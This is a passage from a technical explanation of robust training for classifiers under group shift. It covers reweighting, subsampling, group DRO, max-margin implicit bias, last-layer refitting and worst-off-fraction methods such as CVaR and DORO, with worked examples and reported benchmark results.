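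The lowest achievable loss is unknown in practice, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by fitting models to each group alone and testing them on held-out cases. These estimates are poor for small groups, so the team subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each one. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, this lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027. In that test, where the hospitals shared no features, their method had a higher worst-group excess loss than the alternatives. It did better on a national health survey where they had given the groups features of very different quality. Their models also differ from standard ones in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to using excess loss.

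### Weights that depend on the group

In the separate-features example, every method so far takes accuracy from one group to give it to the other. Letting the weights differ by group avoids this, provided that the model may use each person's group. With g coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, and the products g × x₁ and g × x₂ as extra inputs, ordinary training finds:

score = 1.099x₁ + 1.099x₂ + 1.099(g × x₁) − 1.099(g × x₂)

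In each group, this score equals the score from a model fitted to that group alone, so accuracy is 90% in both. In the version where x₂ is less reliable, accuracy is 90% in A and 70% in B, which is the best any rule based on these features can achieve in each group.

Each group now has its own weights, so the groups' shares no longer affect the best weights and reweighting the examples is unnecessary. But B's weights are estimated only from B's examples, so they are less precise than weights shared by both groups. When B has few examples, a penalty on the product terms is a reasonable compromise, since it keeps the two groups' weights similar unless the data show a clear difference.

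Errors in the group labels reduce accuracy. If the records give the wrong group for 10% of patients, accuracy in the separate-features example falls from 90% to 86%, still far above the balanced model's 70%. In the reversing-feature example, a model with group-dependent weights is 95% accurate when the records are perfect, but it applies a rule that is right only 5% of the time to each patient recorded in the wrong group. If more than one record in six is wrong, a model that uses only the stable feature is more accurate.

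### What balancing costs in data

Reweighting makes a model rely heavily on a few examples, so its weights vary more from sample to sample. The effective sample size gives a rough measure of this loss. If λ is B's share of the training loss, it is:

effective sample size = 1 / (λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A)

With 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, ordinary training has λ = 0.1 and an effective sample size of 1,000. Weighting the groups equally reduces the effective sample size to 360, because each B example counts nine times as much as each A example. Subsampling reduces it to 200. In the version with the less reliable x₂, group DRO's final weights reduce it to about 150.

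The loss of precision does little harm in the reversing-feature example. With equal weights, the shortcut's estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.09, and with subsampling about 0.12. Either way it stays far below the stable feature's 1.386. Exact balance isn't necessary either, which agrees with the finding by Pan and colleagues that many uneven mixes do nearly as well:

| B's share of the loss | Effective sample | Shortcut's weight | Accuracy if shares stay the same | Accuracy after the swap | Log loss after the swap |
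|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.815 | 86% | 14% | 1.22 |
| 20% | 900 | 1.208 | 80% | 80% | 0.91 |
| 30% | 692 | 0.754 | 80% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 360 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 123 | −1.815 | 14% | 86% | 0.31 |

Doubling B's share of the loss to 20% restores accuracy after the swap and reduces the effective sample size by only a tenth. Correcting the probabilities requires a larger share, because at 20% the log loss after the swap is still worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%.

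Subsampling wastes more data as the number of groups grows, because every group shrinks to the size of the smallest. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images but only 56 in its smallest group, so balancing its four groups leaves 224. Subsampling still often works surprisingly well. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) compares published worst-group accuracies for subsampling with those for the best method on each dataset. On CelebA, subsampling discarded 97% of the data and scored 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best method. On CivilComments it scored 71.8%, compared with 72.0%, and on Waterbirds it was slightly ahead. It did badly on MultiNLI, scoring 68.9% compared with 78.0%.

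Chatterji and colleagues also prove a limit that helps explain these results. It applies to classifiers that rely only on the data changing smoothly, when the test population has equal numbers from each group. If the groups are the two labels, or if their features barely overlap, then in the worst case no such classifier's excess error can shrink faster than 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of minority examples. More majority examples don't lower this limit, and halving it takes eight times as many minority examples.

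Logistic regression makes much stronger assumptions, so this limit doesn't directly apply to it. In the reversing-feature example, group A's 900 examples help to estimate the stable feature's weight, which is the same in both groups, so discarding 800 of them loses useful information. Reweighting is usually the better choice for a model with few features and a small minority. Subsampling makes more sense when the data are so plentiful that training time is the main concern. Builders who subsample can recover some of the lost precision by fitting several models to different random draws and averaging them.

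### The best weights for a limited sample

Because large weights reduce precision, the best weights for a finite sample usually lie between the training shares and the future shares. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work this out for linear regression with two groups that differ only in the constant. If d is the number of features, n the number of examples, σ² the variance of the noise and Δ the difference between the groups' constants, the best share of the loss for B is approximately:

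λ = (future share + η × training share) / (1 + η)

η = σ²(d + 1) / (n × Δ² × training share × (1 − training share))

Suppose B makes up 10% of 1,000 training examples and half of future cases, and σ² and Δ² are both 1. The best share of the loss for B is 46% with 10 features, 36% with 50 and 29% with 100. As the sample grows, η shrinks towards zero and the best share approaches 50%.

Asiaee and Aryan derive a rule of the same form for a broader class of regularised models, including logistic regression. The best weights stay closer to the training shares when the minority is small or when the groups need similar models. Because the constants in the rule are hard to know, Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying a range of weights between the training and future shares. They choose the weights with the lowest cross-validated loss, calculated with the held-out cases weighted to match the future shares.

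One test of reweighting used logistic regression on 2,000 artificial examples with 50 features. Group B made up 10% of the training data and half of the test data, and the two groups needed different coefficients. Average log loss was lowest, at 0.542, when B was reweighted to about 30% of the training data. It was 0.551 with ordinary training and 0.556 with full reweighting to 50%. Full reweighting was slightly worse than no reweighting, but all these differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs.

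The gains on real data were also small. On census records, where women made up 10% of the training data and half of the test data, the intermediate weights predicted income with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training. For predicting reoffending, the accuracies were 66.8% and 65.2%. When only five of 500 training examples were women, full reweighting lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 81.3%, while the intermediate weights gave 82.3%. With so few minority examples, the intermediate weights help mainly by avoiding the loss of accuracy that full reweighting can cause.

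Holstege and colleagues found larger gains when they retrained the last layer of neural networks, which amounts to logistic regression on the features the network learned. They repeatedly adjusted the group weights to lower the loss on a validation set, refitting the layer each time. This significantly improved the measure it targeted, at the 5% level, in 8 of the 15 combinations of three datasets and five existing methods. Five of the improvements exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points. The gains were largest on Waterbirds, the dataset with the smallest groups.

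On CelebA the benefit peaked with only about 10% of the data. It shrank at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to guide the choice. Someone with only a few minority examples can't estimate good weights from them either, and would do better to collect more.

The builders can also choose a separate weight for every example. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a small set with group labels to learn weights for the examples in a larger set without group labels. This improved worst-group accuracy by an average of one percentage point over the best earlier method that used as many group labels.

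### Who bears the cost of fairness weights

People also use the word "reweighting" for a method from research on fairness, and its weights are different. The method of Kamiran and Calders gives each example this weight:

weight = share of its group × share of its label / share of examples with both

These weights give every group the same proportion of each label but leave the groups' sizes unchanged. In both small examples, A and B already have the same label proportions, so every weight equals one and retraining to prepare for a majority flip would return the original model.

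In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied which group these weights harm when the groups' true rates of "yes" cases differ. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each. In the most striking case, the minority made up a fifth of the population, and a condition affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority. With the fairness weights, logistic regression missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. When the majority had the higher rate, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 percentage points.

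The weights pull each group's predicted risk towards the average for the whole population. A large group mostly determines that average, so its predictions hardly move, while a small group's predictions move much further. Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern with five other kinds of model. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so checking only overall accuracy would have missed the harm. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases.

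Simple group balancing would probably not have caused this harm in the simulation. The model included group membership as an input and had the right form for both groups, so changing the groups' shares would not change its best coefficients. The fairness weights cause the shift because they also depend on the label.

The simulation assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If doctors screen a minority less often and miss some of its cases, the condition will look rarer in that group than it is. The same weights would then raise the group's predicted risk and might correct part of the error. Before using the weights, the builders need to find out whether a difference in recorded cases comes from differences in health or in who gets tested.

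## When the model can fit every training example

A linear model can classify separable data without any training errors. When it does, group weights have almost no effect, and a balanced logistic regression can rely on the shortcut as heavily as an unbalanced one.

Training data are separable mainly when they have many features. If there are at least as many features as training examples, some set of weights will almost always classify every example correctly, even if the labels are random. A hospital might have 5,000 genetic measurements on each of 300 patients, for example. The data are also often separable when logistic regression is fit to features that a neural network computes from images or text. The usual signs are 100% training accuracy, probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and weights that keep growing the longer the solver runs.

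### Where the weights end up

On separable data, the log loss has no minimum. Once every margin is positive, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights grow as long as training continues. The proportions between the weights still converge, and the yes-or-no predictions depend only on those proportions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the log loss brings these proportions towards those of the maximum-margin rule, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all rules that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

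This happens because the log loss is almost exactly exp(−margin) at large margins. An example with a margin of 5 therefore affects the weights about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. As the margins grow, only the examples with the smallest margins determine the rule.

Group weights hardly disturb this process. Multiplying an example's loss by 9 gives

9 × exp(−margin) = exp(−(margin − 2.2))

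which is the unweighted loss at a margin 2.2 lower. That makes a real difference when margins are around 3, but as they keep growing, a fixed difference of 2.2 becomes negligible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler argument. A weight of 9 has the same effect as nine copies of the example, and copying an example doesn't change the smallest margin of any rule. Ordinary training, equal group weights and any other positive weights therefore all lead to the same maximum-margin rule by different paths.

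The path can be very long. After t steps, the distance to the maximum-margin rule typically shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t), so halving it means squaring the number of steps. For example, suppose the stable feature always matches the label and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time. The maximum-margin rule ignores the shortcut. If the weights start at zero and the steps are small, the sum S and difference D of the two weights follow:

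S + exp(S) = 1 + 1.8t
D + exp(D) = 1 + 0.2t

Here t is the number of steps times the step size. Ordinary training gives:

| t | Stable feature's weight | Shortcut's weight | Ratio of shortcut to stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 4.03 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The shortcut keeps the weight it gained early in training and becomes less important only because the stable feature's weight slowly grows. Giving the groups equal weight would keep the shortcut's weight at exactly zero throughout. Reweighting helps here because the model starts out in the direction it would otherwise reach only eventually, but it can't help when the maximum-margin rule itself relies on the shortcut.

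The rule can depend on how the model is fitted. Soudry and colleagues note that their result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different rule. As the penalty strength shrinks towards zero, a ridge penalty leads to the same maximum-margin rule, while an L1 penalty leads to the rule with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

### A forgotten record number

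Forgetting to remove the record number, a common mistake in preparing data, makes the reversing-feature example separable. Suppose someone does this when training on 900 records from group A and 100 from group B. The software treats the record number as a category and creates 1,000 extra columns, each equal to 1 for one record and 0 for the others. The model can now correct its prediction for any training record without affecting the rest. New patients have zeros in all these columns, so their predictions depend only on the two real features.

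Correcting a record in this way is a form of memorising, and it increases the sum of squared weights. A rule based only on the stable feature misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 records, which the model then has to memorise. A rule based only on the shortcut misclassifies 140, with 45 in A and 95 in B. Giving every record a margin of at least 1 takes a sum of squared weights of about 640 with the first rule and about 482 with the second. The combination of the two features with the smallest sum, 379, puts a weight of 0.36 on the stable feature and 0.57 on the shortcut. The shortcut therefore outweighs the stable feature whenever the two disagree, as in ordinary training. This calculation doesn't involve the group weights.

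Subsampling does change it. With 100 records from each group, the stable feature is wrong about 40 records and the shortcut about 100, so the maximum-margin rule uses only the stable feature. These are the accuracies on new patients after unpenalised training:

| Training | Without record numbers: A | B | With record numbers: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Equal group weights | 80% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
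| Subsampling | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The record numbers cancel the whole benefit of reweighting. Someone who looks only at training accuracy would see 100% in both groups.

### Memorising the minority or part of everyone

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* makes the same argument for models with many irrelevant features. If each example has thousands of random measurements, their combination is nearly unique and can be used to identify that example. A rule that uses a clear shortcut fits the majority and has to memorise only the minority, while a rule that uses a noisy stable feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples, because noise makes the feature misleading for some examples in every group. When the majority is large enough, memorising the minority takes smaller weights than memorising that fraction.

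The researchers tested this on 3,000 artificial training points, 90% of them from the majority. Each point had 100 stable features with a noise variance of 100 and 100 shortcut features with a noise variance of 1. In the normal model's terms, the stable features have a separability of 1 and the shortcut features have a separability of 100, so even the best rule based on the stable features is wrong 15.9% of the time. The researchers fitted logistic regression with equal group weights to random combinations of these features, and made the model larger by adding more combinations.

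The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. In much larger models, this error levelled off at about 55%, which is worse than guessing, although their average error was lower. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with pure noise, or kept it but made the groups equal in size, a large model did best in the worst group too. So a large model hurts the worst group only when the majority is large and the shortcut is clear enough relative to the stable features.

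Tests on photographs gave similar results. On Waterbirds, a logistic regression with 90 random combinations of image features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted every training image had at least 42.4%. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the smallest network to more than 60% in networks that fitted every training image. All these models used equal group weights, and without them worst-group error was high at every model size.

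The paper also proves that the contrast can be extreme. Its theorem concerns one stable feature, one shortcut and a number of pure noise features. The maximum-margin rule has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with high probability, under these conditions:

- The majority makes up at least 2,000 in every 2,001 examples, and the minority has at least 100.
- The stable feature's noise variance is at least 1.
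- The shortcut is almost free of noise. With 200,000 majority examples, its variance can be at most about 0.004.
- There are enough noise features, and their total variance is small compared with the size of the majority.

Without noise features, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below one quarter. This half of the theorem assumes unlimited data, a majority of 2,000 in 2,001, a stable feature with a noise variance of 1 and a shortcut with no noise. The normal model gives an error of 15.9% for the same case. Few real datasets are this lopsided, so the theorem shows that memorising can ruin a balanced model, but not how often it will. The simulation is more useful on that point because the damage was serious with a majority of only 90%.

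### When the stable feature is always right

The failure can occur even when the stable features always determine the label. Nagarajan and colleagues studied such tasks and found two separate reasons why linear models still use the shortcut.

They call one of them geometric skew. In their image data, fitting more examples with a maximum-margin rule took larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases. A model can use the shortcut to classify the majority and then needs the stable features only for the minority, which takes smaller weights than fitting everyone with the stable features. Measure the size of a set of weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. If R is the size needed for the minority alone divided by the size needed for everyone, and the shortcut is coded +1 or −1, the shortcut's weight satisfies:

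1 − 2√R ≤ shortcut's weight ≤ 1/R − 1

If R is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. When the shortcut reverses, an example's margin then drops from 1 to −0.2 or lower, and the model misclassifies it. If R is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and the model still classifies the same example correctly.

The other reason is statistical skew, the slow path in the table above. The maximum-margin rule doesn't use the shortcut, but training stops long before reaching that rule. The earlier experiment with copied majority images isolates this effect, because copies change the path without changing the maximum-margin rule. Reweighting removes statistical skew but not geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear models without either skew don't rely on the shortcut in tasks that meet certain conditions, including that the stable features have the same distribution in every group.

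Another of their experiments resembles a majority flip with no obvious shortcut. They trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, most with a blue tint and a few with a green one. The tint had no relation to the animal. When every test image was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute this to a hidden link between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. A check for correlation between the group and the label would not have found this link.

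*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a small logistic regression example that combines these effects. The stable attribute always matches the label, and the shortcut attribute matches it 90% of the time (a correlation of 0.8). Each attribute produces a feature equal to +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. A classifier using only the stable feature would be wrong about once in 100 billion cases. The example also includes 1,200 features of pure noise. It multiplies the shortcut feature by 4 and the noise features by 20, and leaves the stable feature unchanged.

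This scaling makes the shortcut attractive. To give a typical example a margin of 1, the stable feature needs a weight of 1, while the shortcut needs only 0.25, or 0.06 when squared. Memorising is cheap as well. The noise values of one example have a combined squared length of about 10,800, so raising a minority example's margin from −1 to 1 adds only about 0.0004 to the sum of squared weights. The shortcut also leads from the start. After the first step of ordinary training, it contributes nearly 13 times as much to a majority example's score as the stable feature does. (The paper describes the shortcut as much faster to learn than the noise, which is hard to square with so large a noise scale, so the example is a better guide to the pattern than to exact speeds.)

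In eight runs, models trained the ordinary way used the shortcut for the majority and memorised the minority. Subsampling led the model to rely on the stable feature. Reweighting also gave good worst-group accuracy, but only if training stopped at the right moment, after which it declined. The theory predicts this decline when models partway through training are better than the one it converges to.

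### Why discarding data can help

Subsampling changes the maximum-margin rule because it removes the majority examples that favored the shortcut. On CelebA, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* compares a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data with a small reweighted network trained on all of it. The large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small one, while their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Because the networks also differ in size, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subsampling. Large reweighted networks, which are a closer comparison for the large subsampled network, had a worst-group error above 60%.

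*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason, which applies even if the model has no noise features to memorise with. The maximum-margin rule depends on the most extreme training examples, and a larger group usually has more extreme ones. For example, the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, and the highest of 900 about 3.2. The majority's examples therefore extend further towards the boundary between the labels and tilt it. If the values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest value in both groups is almost exactly 1 and the tilt disappears.

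They prove both cases for data in which the stable feature can separate the labels. If the majority's extreme values exceed the minority's by more than about twice the shortcut's shift, ordinary training approaches the rule that would be best if the minority didn't exist, and subsampling has a lower worst-group error. If the difference in extremes becomes negligible compared with that shift, as it does for evenly spread values, ordinary training approaches the rule that uses only the stable feature, and subsampling brings no benefit.

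Bounded features don't guarantee safety, however. In the record-number example, both real features are always +1 or −1, but subsampling still helps a lot because the stable feature is sometimes wrong and memorising its errors takes large weights.

On real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that refitting a network's last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large when they used only the four most important combinations of the network's features. When they plotted these combinations, the values had tails. This fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly, since a linear model with four features probably can't fit all the training images.

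The main drawback of subsampling is again a loss of precision. With 100 minority examples and 5,000 features, the balanced sample of 200 is separable too, and any rule fitted to it will be noisy.

### Penalties, early stopping and other losses

The alternative is to keep all the data and prevent the model from reaching the maximum-margin rule. A ridge penalty does this by penalising the large weights the model needs to memorise examples. In the record-number example with equal group weights, when the stable feature and the shortcut disagree, the model always follows the stable feature if scikit-learn's setting C is below about 36, and the shortcut if C is above it. The default, C = 1, is below that threshold, but the library's built-in search tries values up to 10,000. The shortcut is right more often in the training mix, so a search for the highest average accuracy would pick a value that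 undoes the reweighting.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, large reweighted models on Waterbirds and the artificial data had the lowest worst-group error with a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, but the lowest average error with almost no penalty. Penalties did not help unweighted models, and subsampled models did well at most penalty strengths. Even with a strong penalty, small networks still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA. Anyone who combines reweighting with a penalty should choose the penalty's strength by worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

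An L1 penalty is riskier. In the record-number example, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the stable feature's weight becomes exactly zero, so the model uses only the shortcut.

Early stopping works because memorising is slow. In the record-number example with equal group weights, the initial gradient has size 0.30 for the stable feature's weight but only 0.0025 for the weight on a single B record's column. The model therefore learns the real features long before it memorises any record. Knowing when to stop is difficult because it again requires held-out data with group labels. Early stopping is also awkward with the standard solvers for logistic regression, which take a few large steps.

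Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They trace the problem to the log loss's exponential tail, which turns a group weight into a fixed difference in margin, and a fixed difference matters less as margins grow. Their loss follows the log loss at small margins and then falls much more slowly, for example as 1/margin. Multiplying 1/margin by 9 is the same as dividing the margin by 9, which still matters when margins are large. The final rule therefore depends on the group weights even when the model fits every training example.

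This loss would solve the record-number example. With the 1/margin tail, the model follows the stable feature if each B record has more than 5.8 times the weight of an A record, and the usual balancing weights give it 9 times the weight. Those weights aren't always large enough. Wang and colleagues analysed a case in which the two labels differ in frequency and found that the weights should grow with the cube of the imbalance, so with a tenfold imbalance each rare example would need about 1,000 times the weight of a common one. In that setting, the error of their method can fall to zero as the data grow, while the maximum-margin rule's error stays above one eighth if the imbalance is severe. Their proof covers imbalance between labels but not between groups.

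They also trained networks on 2% of CelebA, where the smallest of the four groups had just 33 images. When the networks fitted every training image, reweighting had little effect with the standard loss, but with the new loss it raised accuracy on a balanced test set. Squaring the weights raised it further. With early stopping, the new loss had a much less clear advantage on CelebA, so stopping early with the standard loss can provide part of the benefit. Standard packages for logistic regression don't offer such losses, and the outputs of a model trained with one no longer estimate probabilities in the usual way.

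### Refitting only the last layer

Holstege and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a neural network, which is itself a logistic regression. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used a method called deep feature reweighting, which replaces only this layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Compute its features for held-out examples with known groups.
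3. Draw a random subset with equal numbers from every group and fit a logistic regression to it.
4. Repeat the third step ten times and average the weights.

The held-out data matter because the network has already fitted its training images, and its features may separate them almost perfectly. Refitting on those images would cause the same problem.

On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO reached 90.6% without refitting and 90% with it. Across six image and text datasets, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. Ordinary networks had therefore learned the stable features about as well as specially trained ones, but their last layer gave those features too little weight. Refitting can't supply a feature the network never learned, and it needs enough held-out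 examples from the smallest group.

Work from 2025 asks how best to weight the examples in this final step. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the middle ground where the model has fewer features than examples but not far fewer. They considered two labels, one rarer than the other, and looked for the weight on the rare label that makes the error rates equal. With n₁ common examples, n₂ rare ones and d features, their formula simplifies to:

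weight = (2n₁ − d) / (2n₂ − d)

With very few features, the best weight for the rare group is the usual ratio n₁/n₂, which is 9 for 900 common and 100 rare examples. It rises to 11.7 with 50 features, 17 with 100 and 33 with 150. At 200 features, twice the number of rare examples, the formula fails and no weight can make the two groups' errors equal. Group weights therefore become less effective gradually, well before the data have as many features as examples. In the same theory, the best weights also give a lower error than subsampling, and the advantage grows with the number of features.

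This differs from the earlier advice of Holstege and colleagues and of Asiaee and Aryan to use weights below full balance when data are scarce, because the aims differ. They minimise the average loss in deployment, where large weights add noise, while Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error on the worse-off label, which rises when data are scarce. Stromberg and colleagues' formula also assumes squared loss and normally distributed features with equal noise.

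For real networks, d can't be the number of features, because most features carry little information. Stromberg and colleagues counted the combinations of features that explain 99% of the variation, and found three for CelebA and two for an image task based on CIFAR-10. With 20 examples for refitting, the resulting weights did better than the usual ratio. With 1,000 examples on CelebA, the formula gives nearly the usual ratio, and neither was the best weight.

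Qiao and colleagues, whose method learns a separate weight for each example, also refit only the last layer. They set aside about a tenth of the training data, train the network on the rest, and fit the last layer to the part they set aside, with a ridge penalty. They then estimate how a small change in each example's weight would affect the loss of the worst-off groups in a separate labelled set, adjust the weights and refit. The penalty and the unseen data keep the weights effective. These are the worst-group accuracies they report:

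| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| Last layer refitted with learned weights | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Most of the gain from learned weights over balanced refitting comes from MultiNLI, and on CelebA they did slightly worse. Balanced refitting is probably good enough for most users. Learned weights have a clearer advantage when the labels are unreliable. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data used for refitting, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the method gave nearly all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. The method lowers average accuracy, and it needs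 two separate sets with group labels, one for learning the weights and one for choosing the final model. Using the same set for both led to overfitting.

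## Retraining when the groups are not labelled

Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all require labels showing which training examples belong to the minority, and often nobody recorded them. A hospital may have merged its records without noting which scanner was used, or a lender may be barred from storing the attribute that defines the groups. Most methods that work without these labels rely on minority examples tending to have a high loss. Some minimise the loss on the examples where it is highest, whichever group they come from. Others train a first model, use the examples it gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority, and train again.

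### Which examples the first model gets wrong

How useful the clue is depends on where the mistakes come from:

minority's share of mistakes = minority's share of the data × its error rate / overall error rate

In the reversing-feature example, the ordinary model misclassifies 95% of B and 14% of all cases, so B's share of the mistakes is 0.10 × 0.95 / 0.14 = 68%. In the separate-features example, it misclassifies 50% of B and again 14% of all cases, so B's share is 36%. The other 64% of mistakes are cases from A in which x₁ happened to be wrong. The overall accuracy is the same in both examples, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

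A better way of inferring the groups wouldn't help much in the separate-features example. Half the examples where only x₂ matches the label come from B. Where both features match, only x₁ matches, or neither matches, B makes up 10% or less. So no method that uses only the features and the label can pick out a set of examples that comes mostly from B.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* derives a similar formula for a model that nearly always follows the shortcut. If the shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training data, as in Waterbirds, and the model departs from it 2% of the time, minority examples make up 72% of the mistakes. But the paper counts every example with a misleading shortcut as minority. By that definition, all the mistakes in the reversing-feature example are minority examples, including the 32% that come from A. Mistakes therefore appear to identify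 the minority better on benchmarks that define groups by label and attribute than they would if the groups were hospitals or regions.

Wrong labels make the model's mistakes an even weaker clue to group membership. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels in the reversing-feature example reduces B's share of the mistakes from 68% to 41%.

### Minimising the loss of the worst-off fraction

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a family of methods that give more weight to examples with a high loss. The simplest member minimises the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of the examples. This average, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the lowest value that any cut-off η gives to:

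η + average of max(loss − η, 0) / α

Only examples with a loss above the cut-off affect the weights, and the cut-off moves as the model changes. The average loss of any group that makes up at least α of the data cannot exceed the training objective, so the builders need only a lower limit on the minority's share of the data. With log loss the problem is convex, like ordinary logistic regression.

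Duchi and Namkoong tested the approach in a simulation with 1,000 training points, 90% from one group and 10% from another. The task was linear regression with two features, and the training methods were not given the group labels. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss. The robust methods lowered the minority's loss by more than they raised the average loss. To choose the settings, the researchers sorted the data by outcome into five equal parts, held out a fifth of each, and picked the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out part. This improved the minority's results and raised the average loss only slightly, although the five parts were not the true groups.

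They also prove that, for linear regression with normally distributed noise, the fitted line approaches the one with the lowest worst-group loss as α shrinks to zero. Very large errors then come almost entirely from the group that the line fits worst, so the examples with the highest loss do identify that group.

Classification with noisy features is different. These are the weights that the method gives in the two small examples:

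| Worst-off fraction | Reversing-feature: stable feature | Reversing-feature: shortcut | Separate-features: x₁ | Separate-features: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary training) | 1.386 | 1.815 | 1.857 | 0.340 |
| 50% | 0.738 | 1.167 | 0.944 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting α to the minority's true share of 10% produces a model that gives everyone a probability of 50%. In both examples this happens whenever α is at most 28%, twice the 14% error rate of the most accurate rule. Any rule that makes a definite prediction is wrong about at least 14% of the examples, so the 10% with the highest loss would all be mistakes, and their log loss would exceed the 0.69 from predicting 50%. The model is useless, although the guarantee still holds, since B's log loss has fallen to 0.69 from 1.33 in one example and 0.94 in the other.

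With a larger α, the yes-or-no answers are the same as in ordinary training. In the reversing-feature example, switching from the shortcut to the stable feature would raise the error rate from 14% to 20%. Group labels would show that most of the shortcut's mistakes come from one small group, but a method that uses only losses has no basis for choosing the higher error rate. In the separate-features example, the method even removes x₂, the one feature that works in B, for any α between 28% and 78%.

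The approach does better when the labels are clean and the task is easy. Duchi and Namkoong trained a multi-class logistic regression on neural-network features of handwritten digits, with a small share of typewritten ones mixed in, using a version that penalises the squares of the losses above the cut-off. When 10% of the training digits were typewritten, the error on typewritten digits fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. When 1% were typewritten, it fell only from 6.0% to 5.2%, though the error on the difficult digit 9 fell from 10.7% to 5.8%. The error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. Few mistakes were unavoidable, so the extra weight probably went to examples that the model could learn.

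### Outliers among the worst-off

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* that noise can badly disrupt this kind of training. They trained a small neural network to predict reoffending from 5,049 records in the COMPAS dataset. Two versions of worst-off training gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. The researchers then removed the 200 training records with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining records, both versions were accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both versions of worst-off training became inaccurate and unstable again.

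As with group DRO, noisy examples keep a high loss and so receive the extra weight meant for the minority. COMPAS also offered little to gain, because ordinary training was 69.3% accurate on average and 68.8% in the worst of the four demographic groups. Nearly a third of the predictions were wrong, but hardly any of those errors were due to a gap between groups.

The remedy, which the researchers call DORO, discards a small fraction of each training batch with the very highest losses and then trains on the worst-off fraction of the rest. In the table below, each pair of figures gives the average accuracy and the accuracy in the worst group:

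| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-off fraction | Worst-off fraction with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 68.5% / 68.2% | 69.4% / 69.1% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 92.9% / 72.2% |
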